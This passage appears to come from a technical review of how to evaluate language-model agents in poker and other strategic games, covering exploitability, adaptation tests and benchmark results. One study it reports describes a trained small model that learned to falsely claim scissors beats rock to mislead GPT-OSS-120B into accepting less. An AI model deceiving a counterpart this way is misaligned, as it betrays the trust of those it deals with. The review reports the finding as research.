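Sampling error also makes a player look more exploitable than it is. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium policy, which bluffs one time in three when it holds the jack and the first player passes, but happens to bluff in 40 of 100 samples. A best response to a 40% bluffing rate would win 0.022 chips per hand more than the game's value. If the player happened to bluff only 27 times, a different best response would appear to gain 0.021, so random errors in either direction look like weaknesses.

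The remedy is to choose the best response using half of the samples and measure its winnings on the other half. In this example, the apparent gain would then average zero. The result no longer exaggerates exploitability, but it may be too low, because a response chosen from limited data may not be the best one.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used this method on six recent models in a version of matching pennies. Two players choose at the same time, and one tries to match the other's choice. Raising one of the matching player's prizes should not change that player's equilibrium policy, which is to choose each action half the time. But at the highest prize setting, every model chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95% of its replies.

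Foster then gave the models access to a random number generator. An opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Gemma 4 seldom used the generator when the prizes were unequal. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used it in most decisions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. These two models may still be exploitable, because Foster had only ten replies per prompt from them, which left the opponent only five to learn from.

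The opponent also responded separately to each version of the prompt, so its gains can come partly from a model's preference for whichever action was listed first, which a real opponent might not know. An evaluator who shuffles the order for every decision should measure the policy averaged over all orders.

### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

When a game has too many information sets to compute an exact best response, evaluators can train an exploiter against a frozen copy of the agent, as in VGC-Bench. To estimate the agent's exploitability, they subtract the game's value to the exploiter from the exploiter's average winnings in fresh games.

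Training a learner against a bot gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the bot is, because training may not find the best opponent. Suppose a learner facing the always-bet bot in Kuhn poker learns to fold the jack and queen and call with the king. It earns (−1 − 1 + 2)/3 = 0 chips per hand, so the bot appears unexploitable. A learner that also called with the queen would earn 0.333 chips per hand.

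*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of many-agent systems, tightens the bound by training three exploiters with different methods and keeping the best result. The evaluator should choose the best exploiter on one batch of games and measure it on another, because the best of three noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

An exploiter's high winnings are good evidence of a weakness in its opponent. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters trained with PPO beat one self-play agent in 96% of games from one side and 91% from the other, and won more than half their games against every other agent in the comparison. Dewey and colleagues trained exploiters against their Liar's Poker bot, Solly, and an early version of Solly lost about one unit per round. They too describe such results as lower bounds.

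In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In their game, two players each get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Both send a message and then propose how many coins they should get.

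After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, GPT-OSS-120B. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it seem to have the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted less than it should have. A similar pattern appeared against GPT-5 nano, though in only one training run. Both opponents used low reasoning effort.

This shows that the method can find weaknesses in a language model, but it doesn't measure exploitability in the strict sense because the game isn't zero-sum. A learner can also earn more by cooperating, and there is no single game value to subtract. Piche and colleagues also trained an exploiter against an agent designed to reward cooperation and punish greed. The exploiter learned to cooperate, which is encouraging, but a stronger one might still have found a weakness.

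When a model is expensive to run, a cheaper option is to train a small network to imitate its recorded moves, train an exploiter against that network, and then test the exploiter on the real model. A poor imitation would weaken the exploiter, but the exploiter's average winnings against the real model would still be a valid lower bound on what an opponent could win.

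## Testing whether an agent adapts to its opponent

An agent's total winnings don't show whether it adapts, because it can score well against varied opponents without adapting to any of them. Chen and colleagues tested several published designs in which a language model reasons at length about its opponent, the coming moves or its past mistakes. In Leduc poker, a solver bot with one fixed policy won 0.914 per game against six styles of opponent. Five of the designs won less: Hypothetical Minds (0.817), Suspicion-Agent (0.717), Agent-Pro (0.478), ReTA (0.383) and EMO (0.319). In Goofspiel, however, Hypothetical Minds won 2.836 and the solver bot only 1.081.

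A single opponent is even less informative, because an agent with a fixed habit may happen to do well against it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), language models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against two rule-based bots. One bot repeated its move after a win and changed it after a loss, while the other did the reverse. A player who always chose rock would lose every round to the first bot once that bot had won with paper, but would win every round against the second once that bot had lost with scissors.

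A test of adaptation needs a pool of opponents that require opposite changes in the agent's play. In Kuhn poker, for example, an agent should bluff constantly against the bot that always folds, but never against the always-bet bot, because it calls every bet.

### Comparing early and late hands

The basic test uses many sessions against one frozen opponent. In half of them the agent sees the earlier hands of the session, and in the other half it sees only the current hand. If E is its average winnings in the early hands and L its average in the late ones, then

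adaptation gain = (L − E with history) − (L − E without history).

The second term removes changes unrelated to the opponent, such as forced bets that rise during a session. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) points out that an agent that improves can appear to fail if its opponents improve at the same time, so the opponent must be frozen.

Three hypothetical agents illustrate what the test can and can't distinguish. The constant bettor always bets and calls. The drifter starts with equilibrium play (α = 0.1) but bets more as its prompt gets longer, whatever the prompt contains. The reader also starts with equilibrium play but learns the best response to each opponent. Without history, all three play the late hands the same way as the early ones. The table gives their winnings per hand with history.

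| Agent | Opponent | Hands 1–20 | Hands 81–100 | Adaptation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bettor | Folder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Constant bettor | Always-bet bot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifter | Folder | 0.144 | 1.000 | +0.856 |
| Drifter | Always-bet bot | 0.111 | 0 | −0.111 |
| Reader | Folder | 0.144 | 1.000 | +0.856 |
| Reader | Always-bet bot | 0.111 | 0.333 | +0.222 |

Against the folder, the drifter is indistinguishable from the reader. Its average gain over both opponents is also positive, at 0.37. Only its separate result against the always-bet bot shows that it isn't adapting to its opponents, so evaluators should report the gain for each opponent.

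The smaller gains take many hands to measure. Against the always-bet bot, the variance of a single hand is about 2.4 for equilibrium play and 2.9 for the best response. With 20 early and 20 late hands per session, a 50% chance of detecting the reader's gain of 0.222 requires about 40 sessions in each condition, or 8,000 hands in total. Kingston and colleagues measured whether their models moved towards a best response over 2,000 hands and got no clear answer in any of 30 cases.

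In a small game, the evaluator can test for adaptation with less compute by stopping a session after 80 hands, keeping that history fixed and sampling the agent's action at every information set. The evaluator can then calculate the agent's expected winnings against the frozen bot, which removes the luck of the cards. For Kuhn poker, this takes about 1,200 model calls per history, and the evaluator should repeat it with several histories in case one is unusual.

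Another option is a game in which equilibrium play gains no advantage over any opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models from 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable patterns, for 300 rounds per game. Random play wins a third of the rounds against every bot, so a win rate that climbs above a third is good evidence of learning. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same bots, and they beat more complex bots. The human results come from Brockbank and Vul (2024), who told participants that each bot's strategy was fixed. Wang and colleagues based the models' prompts on the same instructions, so the result shows that models can find a pattern when they know there is one, but not that they would look for one unprompted.

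### The risk of exploiting an opponent

An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent can be exploited itself. In the second seat of Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player holding the queen calls a bet one time in three. Calling with a higher probability c earns (3c − 1)/9 more per hand against the always-bet bot. But a first player who knows about the change can stop bluffing with the jack and bet every king, which wins (3c − 1)/18 more per hand than the value of the game. Always calling with the queen therefore gains 0.222 chips per hand and risks 0.111. An agent willing to risk only 0.05 could call 63% of the time and gain 0.10.

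In larger games, the agent has to decide where to deviate from equilibrium as well as how far. In one method, the restricted Nash response, the agent takes a model of the opponent and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow that model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. At p = 0 the solution is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. Values in between can keep a good share of the best response's gain while making the agent much less exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against a Leduc bot that calls too often, p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. However, that calculation used an exact model of the bot.

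A real agent has to learn its model from play, and the model may be wrong. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that existing methods don't guarantee a correct model even after unlimited hands against an opponent that never changes. Li and Huang therefore check the agent's policy instead of relying on its model:

1. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations.
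2. It treats a frequency as a flaw only when the confidence sequence lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It computes restricted responses for increasing values of p.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response and plays one only if the figure is within a budget, here 0.15 chips per hand.

The test used Leduc poker against 24 scripted opponents, with 800 hands per match. Gains are measured relative to equilibrium play over the last fifth of the hands.

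| Method | Average gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the learned model, half the time | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a budget | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The second and third methods used the same learned models and won almost the same amount, but one was about 14 times as exploitable as the other. An evaluator who measured only winnings would have missed this difference. To compare safety as well, the evaluator can sample each agent's policy partway through a session and calculate its exploitability.

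The budgeted agent gave up most of its possible winnings to stay safe, winning only 18% of what a perfect best response would have. The method also requires a game small enough for exact calculation, and most of the opponents in these tests were scripted.

Much of the lost gain comes from the time needed to confirm a flaw. Twelve of the 24 opponents deviated slightly in many situations instead of making one or two glaring mistakes. The agent departed from equilibrium against only one of these twelve within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. According to Li and Huang, confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations. An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy throughout a 100-hand poker episode on Game Arena may therefore just be cautious, even though it sees both players' cards after each hand. Tests with short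 sessions need opponents with obvious flaws.

### Scoring what an agent notices

Winnings don't show whether an agent understood its opponent, so some evaluations also score its reasoning. *Poker Arena* had seven language models play 50 no-limit hold'em tournaments of up to 20 hands each, and it rates them on nine axes:

- Five come from the record of actions: bet sizing, composure after bad losses, adaptability, mixing of actions, and awareness of position at the table.
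- Two compare statements in the model's reasoning with the facts: prediction accuracy and factual accuracy.
- Two also use other language models as judges: bluffing and opponent reading.

The models ranked differently by axis scores than by chips won. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, but came fifth on the average of the nine axes. Grok 4 came first on that average and second in chips. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with seven models.

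Half of the opponent-reading score comes from three judges, who rate samples of the model's reasoning from 0 to 2. To earn a 2, a sample must identify a particular opponent, a habit the model has observed and a change of strategy in response. The other half is meant to check whether these reads affect play. It compares how often the model folds, checks, calls, bets, raises or goes all-in while each opponent is still in the hand. The score is higher when these frequencies differ more from one opponent to another.

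That second half can count a fixed policy as adaptation. In the second seat of Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player only checks or bets against the folder, because the folder never bets. Against the always-bet bot, it only folds or calls. The two sets of actions don't overlap, so this player would get the maximum score of 1 without changing its policy. A better measure would compare actions only in the same situation, such as holding the queen and facing a bet.

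The adaptability score has a similar problem. It partly depends on how much a model's style changes from one five-hand window to the next, but the forced bets also rise every five hands, and a sensible player would change its style for that reason alone. The score also hardly separates the seven models, whose results were within 0.024 of each other.

The paper also describes a hand in which a note seems to have changed a decision. Claude held an ace and a queen and reraised an opponent, explaining that, according to its notes, this opponent folded to reraises. The opponent did fold, but Claude might have reraised without the note. An evaluator could test this by replaying the decision many times with the note, without it, and with a note describing the opposite habit.

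*Poker Arena* did test memory as a whole. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten short sessions with notes from earlier play and ten without, on matching deals. The average results in chips per session were:

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.099 |

*Poker Arena* concludes that memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models. However, the paper is inconsistent about which condition included the memory notes. The main discussion assigns them to condition A, but the captions and implementation notes assign them to condition B, which would reverse every effect. None of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.4, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −36 to +265 chips.

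Models in the condition without notes may still have had information about past play, because the standard prompt includes running statistics on how often each opponent enters pots and raises. A model could use those statistics to adapt to its opponents without notes.

### Opponent profiles in economic games

A harness can describe the opponent to an agent instead of leaving the agent to work it out. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, using GLEE, a platform where agents bargain over a shared sum, negotiate the price of an item, or try to persuade a buyer. Five of their agents played 298,357 games over 15 days in August 2026.

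Each of these agents combines hand-written economic rules with Claude Sonnet 5, and the rules take over when Claude is unavailable, exceeds its limits or proposes an illegal move. Their results therefore don't show how well Claude adapts on its own.

A program labelled each opponent with any of seven profiles that fitted its behaviour, such as collaborative, manipulative or hardline. A hardline opponent appeared in 44.6% of negotiation games. The researchers used the large collection of games mainly to describe such patterns, and ran much smaller experiments to test whether information about opponents helps.

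In these experiments, one version of the agent received a more detailed description of the game so far than the other, including how many offers the opponent had made and whether it had refused to concede. For example, if an opponent repeats a bad price three times late in a negotiation, the version with more detail switches to an extreme demand, while the other keeps its standard strategy. Both versions applied the same profile check, so the study doesn't compare knowing a profile with not knowing it.

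The researchers first compared the versions in a simulation. The extra description changed the chosen strategy in 10.5% of bargaining cases, 12.8% of negotiations and 63.9% of persuasion cases. The average score, out of 100, changed by −0.09 in bargaining, +0.23 in negotiation and approximately zero in persuasion. An agent can therefore change its strategy very often in response to information about its opponent without improving its score.

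In live games, the score was a percentile among results for the same role and settings. A positive difference favours the informed version.

| Game | Games analysed, informed and uninformed | Difference, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 17 and 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to 18.6 |
| Negotiation | 50 and 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to 12.2 |
| Persuasion, first test | 46 and 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to 10.2 |
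| Persuasion, second test | 93 and 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to 15.0 |

Every interval includes zero. The samples are small because few games had an automated opponent with the right profile, and the second persuasion test stopped after 866 of 1,000 planned games. In that test, the informed version also used a different method to write its messages and choose its actions. Zhang and colleagues note that the estimate turned positive only when the extra information could change what the agent sent, but the different method could explain the improvement equally well. Hand-written rules also processed the extra description, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could use it.

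### Controls for history, change and names

A longer prompt can change how a model plays regardless of its content, and neither Kingston and colleagues nor *Poker Arena* controlled for this. The usual control is a placebo, irrelevant text of the same length as the real history. A stricter control is a real history from games against a different opponent. The table shows what the drifter and the reader would earn per hand from the always-bet bot after 80 hands.

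| History in the prompt | Drifter | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 0 | 0.111 |
| Hands against the folder | 0 | 0 |
| Hands against the always-bet bot | 0 | 0.333 |

Only the reader's results depend on what the history contains. The swapped history hurts its results, which is strong evidence that it uses the information. The evaluator should keep the history fixed, because new hands would soon reveal the real opponent. A history against an equilibrium player is also useful. Such an opponent has no flaw to exploit, so an agent that moves away from equilibrium after reading that history is probably reacting to noise.

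An opponent that changes its policy midway through a session tests whether the agent keeps watching it. Suppose the folder becomes the always-bet bot after 50 hands. An agent that goes on betting every hand now earns 0, less than equilibrium play would earn, and after 20 such hands it is 6.7 chips behind a best response. The folder never bets or calls, so the first bet or call reveals the change, and the agent has no reason to wait longer before adapting. The evaluator should report winnings before the switch, just after it and at the end of the session.

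The opponent should change without warning. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), players met a new rock-paper-scissors opponent every 40 rounds, but people knew from the instructions to expect this. That design tests whether a player can learn a new opponent, but not whether it notices that the opponent has changed.

Li and Huang also tested two switches less favorable to the agent. In the first, the opponent showed an obvious flaw and then switched to the best response to the agent. The budgeted agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the budget lost 1.25. In the second, the opponent followed equilibrium play for 400 hands before developing a flaw, and the agent never departed from equilibrium to exploit it. One likely reason is that the agent counts all hands since the start, so the first 400 dilute the new evidence. Chen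 and colleagues address this by combining an estimate from the whole history with one from recent hands. The recent estimate responds faster to a change but is noisier.

An opponent's name can also influence play before the first hand. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. People chose lower numbers when they knew their opponents were language models, and more of them chose zero, the equilibrium choice. Language models may also play differently when told who their opponents are.

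*Poker Arena* replaces opponents' names with labels such as "Player 2" and keeps each opponent's label the same so that notes remain useful. Evaluators should still check the prompts that the models receive, because the paper's sample prompt lists opponents by names such as GPT, Gemini and Grok, although Claude's reply to it mentions "Player 3". To test whether an agent responds to the labels, evaluators can swap two opponents' labels before the first hand, change nothing else, and see whether the agent plays that hand differently.

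## Language models at poker

Researchers have tested language models at poker against other language models, a near-equilibrium bot, and bots trained by reinforcement learning or CFR. A model's results depend heavily on its opponent. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came third when ten models played each other, but it lost about as much to the near-equilibrium bot as a player who folds every hand would lose.

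| | Game Arena | GTO Wizard Benchmark | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Nine other language models | One near-equilibrium bot | Four trained bots per game |
| Two-player game | No-limit hold'em, 100 big blinds each | No-limit hold'em, 200 big blinds each | Leduc poker and limit hold'em |
| Hands per model | 180,000 | 5,000 | 100 against each bot |
| What the model sees | All earlier hands of a 100-hand episode | The current hand | The current hand |
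| Correction for luck | Duplicate deals | AIVAT | 50 deals replayed with seats swapped |
| 95% margin, BB/100 | 4 to 12 | 4.5 to 30 | Not reported |

### Against other language models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose ten leading models as of February 2026, and each pair played 20,000 hands. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) scheduled the final leaderboard for 4 February. The prompt encouraged the models to exploit their opponents' habits, and the harness revealed both players' cards after every hand.

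The last three columns of the table show how the models played before the shared cards appeared. At that stage the player with the small blind (the smaller forced bet) acts first.

| Model | BB/100 | 95% interval | Opens with a raise from the small blind | Folds the big blind to a raise | Reraises from the big blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
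| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
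| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 clearly ranks first. Its interval doesn't overlap with any other, and it won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. Its winnings are about nine times those of a strong professional, mostly because its opponents made so many mistakes.

Aggression alone doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both opened with a raise more than 90% of the time, yet they finished 141 BB/100 apart. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models differed more in the later betting rounds. This is plausible, but their analysis covers only the first round. Excessive caution probably hurt Gemini 3 Pro, which folded its big blind to 44% of raises.

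The researchers designed the 100-hand episodes to test adaptation, but the published results average over all hands in an episode, so they don't show whether any model adapted. The researchers have released the full hand records, so others can compare early and late hands.

### How one weak player inflates the totals

Poker is zero-sum, so the ten models' results add up to zero. GPT-5 mini lost an average of 94.9 BB/100 to its nine opponents. Each opponent played a ninth of its hands against GPT-5 mini, so these games raised the average opponent's result by 94.9/9, or 10.5 BB/100.

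If every opponent had won the average amount from GPT-5 mini, removing that model would change the totals but not the order. GPT-5.2 would drop from +46.6 to +40.5, and Gemini 3 Flash would drop from +5.5 to −5.7, becoming a losing player without any change in how it played.

The order can change if some opponents exploit the weak player much more than others. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Its results against the nine opponents average 27.1 BB/100, so they add up to 244. If it won 244 BB/100 from GPT-5 mini, it broke even overall against the other eight.

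The published table of pairings counts matches instead of chips, so any estimate of chips won is rough. If a match is one 100-hand episode and the standard deviation is 13 big blinds per hand, or 130 per match, a player who wins 90% of matches wins about 167 big blinds per match on average. On these assumptions, about two thirds of Grok 4's total came from one opponent. The share would be higher if these two aggressive models played larger pots than usual, which seems likely.

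GPT-5 mini also beat two of its opponents, winning 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps because it raises almost every hand and they fold so often. Both Gemini models might look better relative to their rivals if GPT-5 mini were not in the pool.

### Against a near-equilibrium bot

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's bot, which approximates equilibrium play and doesn't adapt to its opponent. They prompted the model with the opponent's name, an instruction to maximise its expected winnings, and the legal actions with the range of allowed raises. The model replied with an action and a short explanation.

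The table shows some of the results published in March 2026. The researchers' main table gives one standard error for some models and a 95% margin for others, so all the margins below are recalculated from their detailed results.

| Player | BB/100, corrected for luck | 95% margin | BB/100, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 | +29.1 |
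| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 | −173.1 |
| Random player | −284.9 | ±29.6 | −301.7 |

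GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished with more chips than they started with, but with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, luck alone can move a 5,000-hand result by 36 BB/100 in either direction. Without the correction, an evaluator might have reported that they had beaten the bot.

The sample is large enough to show that every model lost and that GPT-5.3 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to rank the top four players in the table. The 6 BB/100 difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance.

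A player who always folds is a useful baseline. Folding loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 BB/100. The measured loss is smaller, probably because the opposing bot sometimes folds first. Neither Grok 4 nor GPT-5.4 without reasoning did clearly better than this baseline. Turning on extra-high reasoning cut GPT-5.4's loss by about 40 BB/100, but playing 5,000 hands this way cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

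#### Misread cards and predictable play

All the models sometimes misread their cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Older models made stranger mistakes. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as five of a kind, and Gemini 3 Pro once saw two queens of spades.

Provost and colleagues think that misreadings explain part of the losses, but for GPT-5.3 that part is probably small. The model lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misread about two hands in every 100, so each misreading would have to cost 8 big blinds on average to explain the whole loss. Mistaking an offsuit ace-six for a suited one rarely costs that much.

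The rest of the loss must come from poor decisions, which the researchers divide into two kinds. An expected-value mistake is an action that never occurs in equilibrium play and loses value against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that occurs in equilibrium play but is taken too often or too rarely.

GTO Wizard's bot, like any solver bot, punishes only expected-value mistakes. GPT-5.3 also seems to make frequency mistakes. When the small blind raised, the model reraised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could save chips by folding to these reraises, but the bot keeps playing its fixed strategy.

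Each model's loss estimates a lower bound on its exploitability. Provost and colleagues go further and call the models "likely highly exploitable". Their charts of opening play support that view, but the researchers didn't measure how much an adaptive opponent would win.

### Leading the peers, losing to the bot

Three models appear in both tests:

| Model | Against other models, February 2026 | Against the near-equilibrium bot, March 2026 |
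|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 finished 42 BB/100 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the tournament between models but 30 BB/100 behind it in play against the bot. Both gaps are too large for chance to explain.

The same reversal is possible in Kuhn poker. In a pool of players that fold, the always-bet bot would finish far ahead of the bot that bets and calls only with the king, but against an equilibrium player it does worse than that bot.

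Grok 4's opening play fits this pattern. It reraised 57% of the time from the big blind, often with its worst hands. This aggression wins chips when opponents fold too often or play badly later in the hand, but a near-equilibrium bot defends often enough that weak reraises lose chips. Gemini 3 Pro's cautious style wins little from weak players but puts fewer chips at risk.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the opponent wasn't the only difference between the evaluations. Against GTO Wizard's bot, the stacks were twice as deep, which allows larger losses, and the models had no earlier hands to learn from. The reasoning settings may also have differed. To isolate the opponent's effect, an evaluator would have to run the bot in Game Arena's harness and keep everything else the same.

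### Against trained bots

Dai and colleagues tested eight language models from 2025 or earlier against four bots in Leduc poker and four in limit hold'em. In both games, the first bot, DQN (deep Q-network), learns to predict the long-run value of each action, and the second, DMC (deep Monte Carlo), learns from the results of complete games. The third uses neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). The fourth uses CFR+, a faster version of CFR, in Leduc poker and Deep CFR, the neural-network version, in limit hold'em.

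Each model played 50 games with fixed random seeds against each bot, then replayed them with the seats swapped. The table shows total winnings over the 100 limit hold'em games for some of the models. The last two rows show a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after extra training.

| Player | NFSP | DQN | DMC | Deep CFR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −53.5 | −188 | −144 | −101 | −121.6 |
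| Qwen3-8B | −69 | −73.5 | −69 | −73.5 | −71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +6 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 | −44.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +43 | 0 | −24 | −205 | −46.5 |
| o4-mini | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 | −42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to play like an expert | −77.5 | −82.5 | −80.5 | −70.2 | −77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use a solver | +60.5 | +63 | +61.5 | −5 | +45.0 |

The paper describes these figures as chips, but they are probably big blinds. The blinds were 1 and 2 chips and all bets were whole chips, so no total in chips could end in a half. Qwen3-8B's results also make more sense in big blinds. It lost between 69 and 73.5 to each of four very different bots, close to the 75 big blinds it would have lost by folding every hand.

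#### Whether 100 games are enough

The results come without margins of error, so judging them requires assuming a standard deviation. If it is 5 big blinds per game in limit hold'em, well below the 13 for no-limit, a total over 100 games has a 95% margin of about 98 big blinds, and the average of these totals over all four bots has a margin of about 49. Replaying the deals with the seats swapped narrows these margins somewhat.

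By this standard, the study supports its broadest claim. All eight models lost to CFR+ in Leduc poker and to Deep CFR in limit hold'em. Luck probably doesn't explain sixteen losses out of sixteen, even though the models shared seeds and so perhaps some of the same luck. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, also lost to every bot in both games, by an average of 206 in limit hold'em.

The sample doesn't support a ranking of the better models. The averages for o4-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1-mini in limit hold'em are within 5 big blinds of each other. Their results against single bots are even less certain, although o4-mini's results against NFSP and DQN are far enough apart to suggest that the two matchups really differ.

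Dai and colleagues also conclude that large models can exploit bots that don't play an equilibrium strategy. In Leduc poker, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN, while GPT-4o won 34 and 53. In their text, Dai and colleagues mistakenly attribute GPT-4.1-mini's results to GPT-4o. But beating a poorly trained bot is weak evidence of skill, and the version of NFSP that Kelidari and colleagues tested without tuning was barely better than a random player at Leduc poker.

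#### The knowing–doing gap

To find out why the models lost, the researchers read the models' written reasoning. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B decided that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, but then raised, an example of the knowing–doing gap. In another, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten too weak to play, although an equity calculator gave the hand about a 60% chance of winning.

They then took 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini score them from 0 to 2. These are the scores for Leduc poker:

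| Model | Uses game theory instead of rules of thumb | Gets the facts right | Acts on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Every model did well at acting on its reasoning, so the knowing–doing gap seems to be the smallest of the three problems. For the small models, wrong facts and crude rules of thumb look far more serious. A model that misjudges its hand will lose even if it acts consistently on that judgement.

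These scores are rough because they rest on only twenty samples per model, and GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, graded its own reasoning as well as that of the other models, though the researchers found high agreement between its grades and human ratings. A model's written reasoning may also differ from whatever determined its move, and a judge that reads only the text can't detect that.

#### What solver tools add

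The researchers first tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B's own play. They trained it on about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on a CFR solver's regrets. Its average loss in limit hold'em fell from 122 to 78, which is still slightly more than it would lose by folding every hand.

They then built ToolPoker, which trains the same model to call a solver. A single call returns the solver's recommended action and figures such as the hand's chance of winning. The training rewarded the model for choosing the solver's action, using the right format and making calls that worked. The model's average result rose to +45 in limit hold'em and from −73 to +7 in Leduc poker.

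The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but most of it probably comes from the solver. A program that sent every decision to the solver and played its answer might do just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. ToolPoker lost 5 to Deep CFR and 3 to CFR+, which the researchers attribute to occasional errors in calling the tool. Losses this small could easily be luck, so the results don't show whether such errors made it play worse.

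ToolPoker won about 60 big blinds per 100 games from each of NFSP, DQN and DMC in limit hold'em, nearly as much as it would have won if they had folded every hand. If that result holds up over more games, these three bots were weak players, and a language model that loses to them is even weaker.

### Newer models

The newest scores against GTO Wizard's bot appear to come from the PokerSkill study, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 BB/100 with a default prompt, the best result so far for a model without expert help. The paper's margins are single standard errors, so the 95% margin is about ±4.9 BB/100, and the result isn't clearly better than GPT-5.3's.

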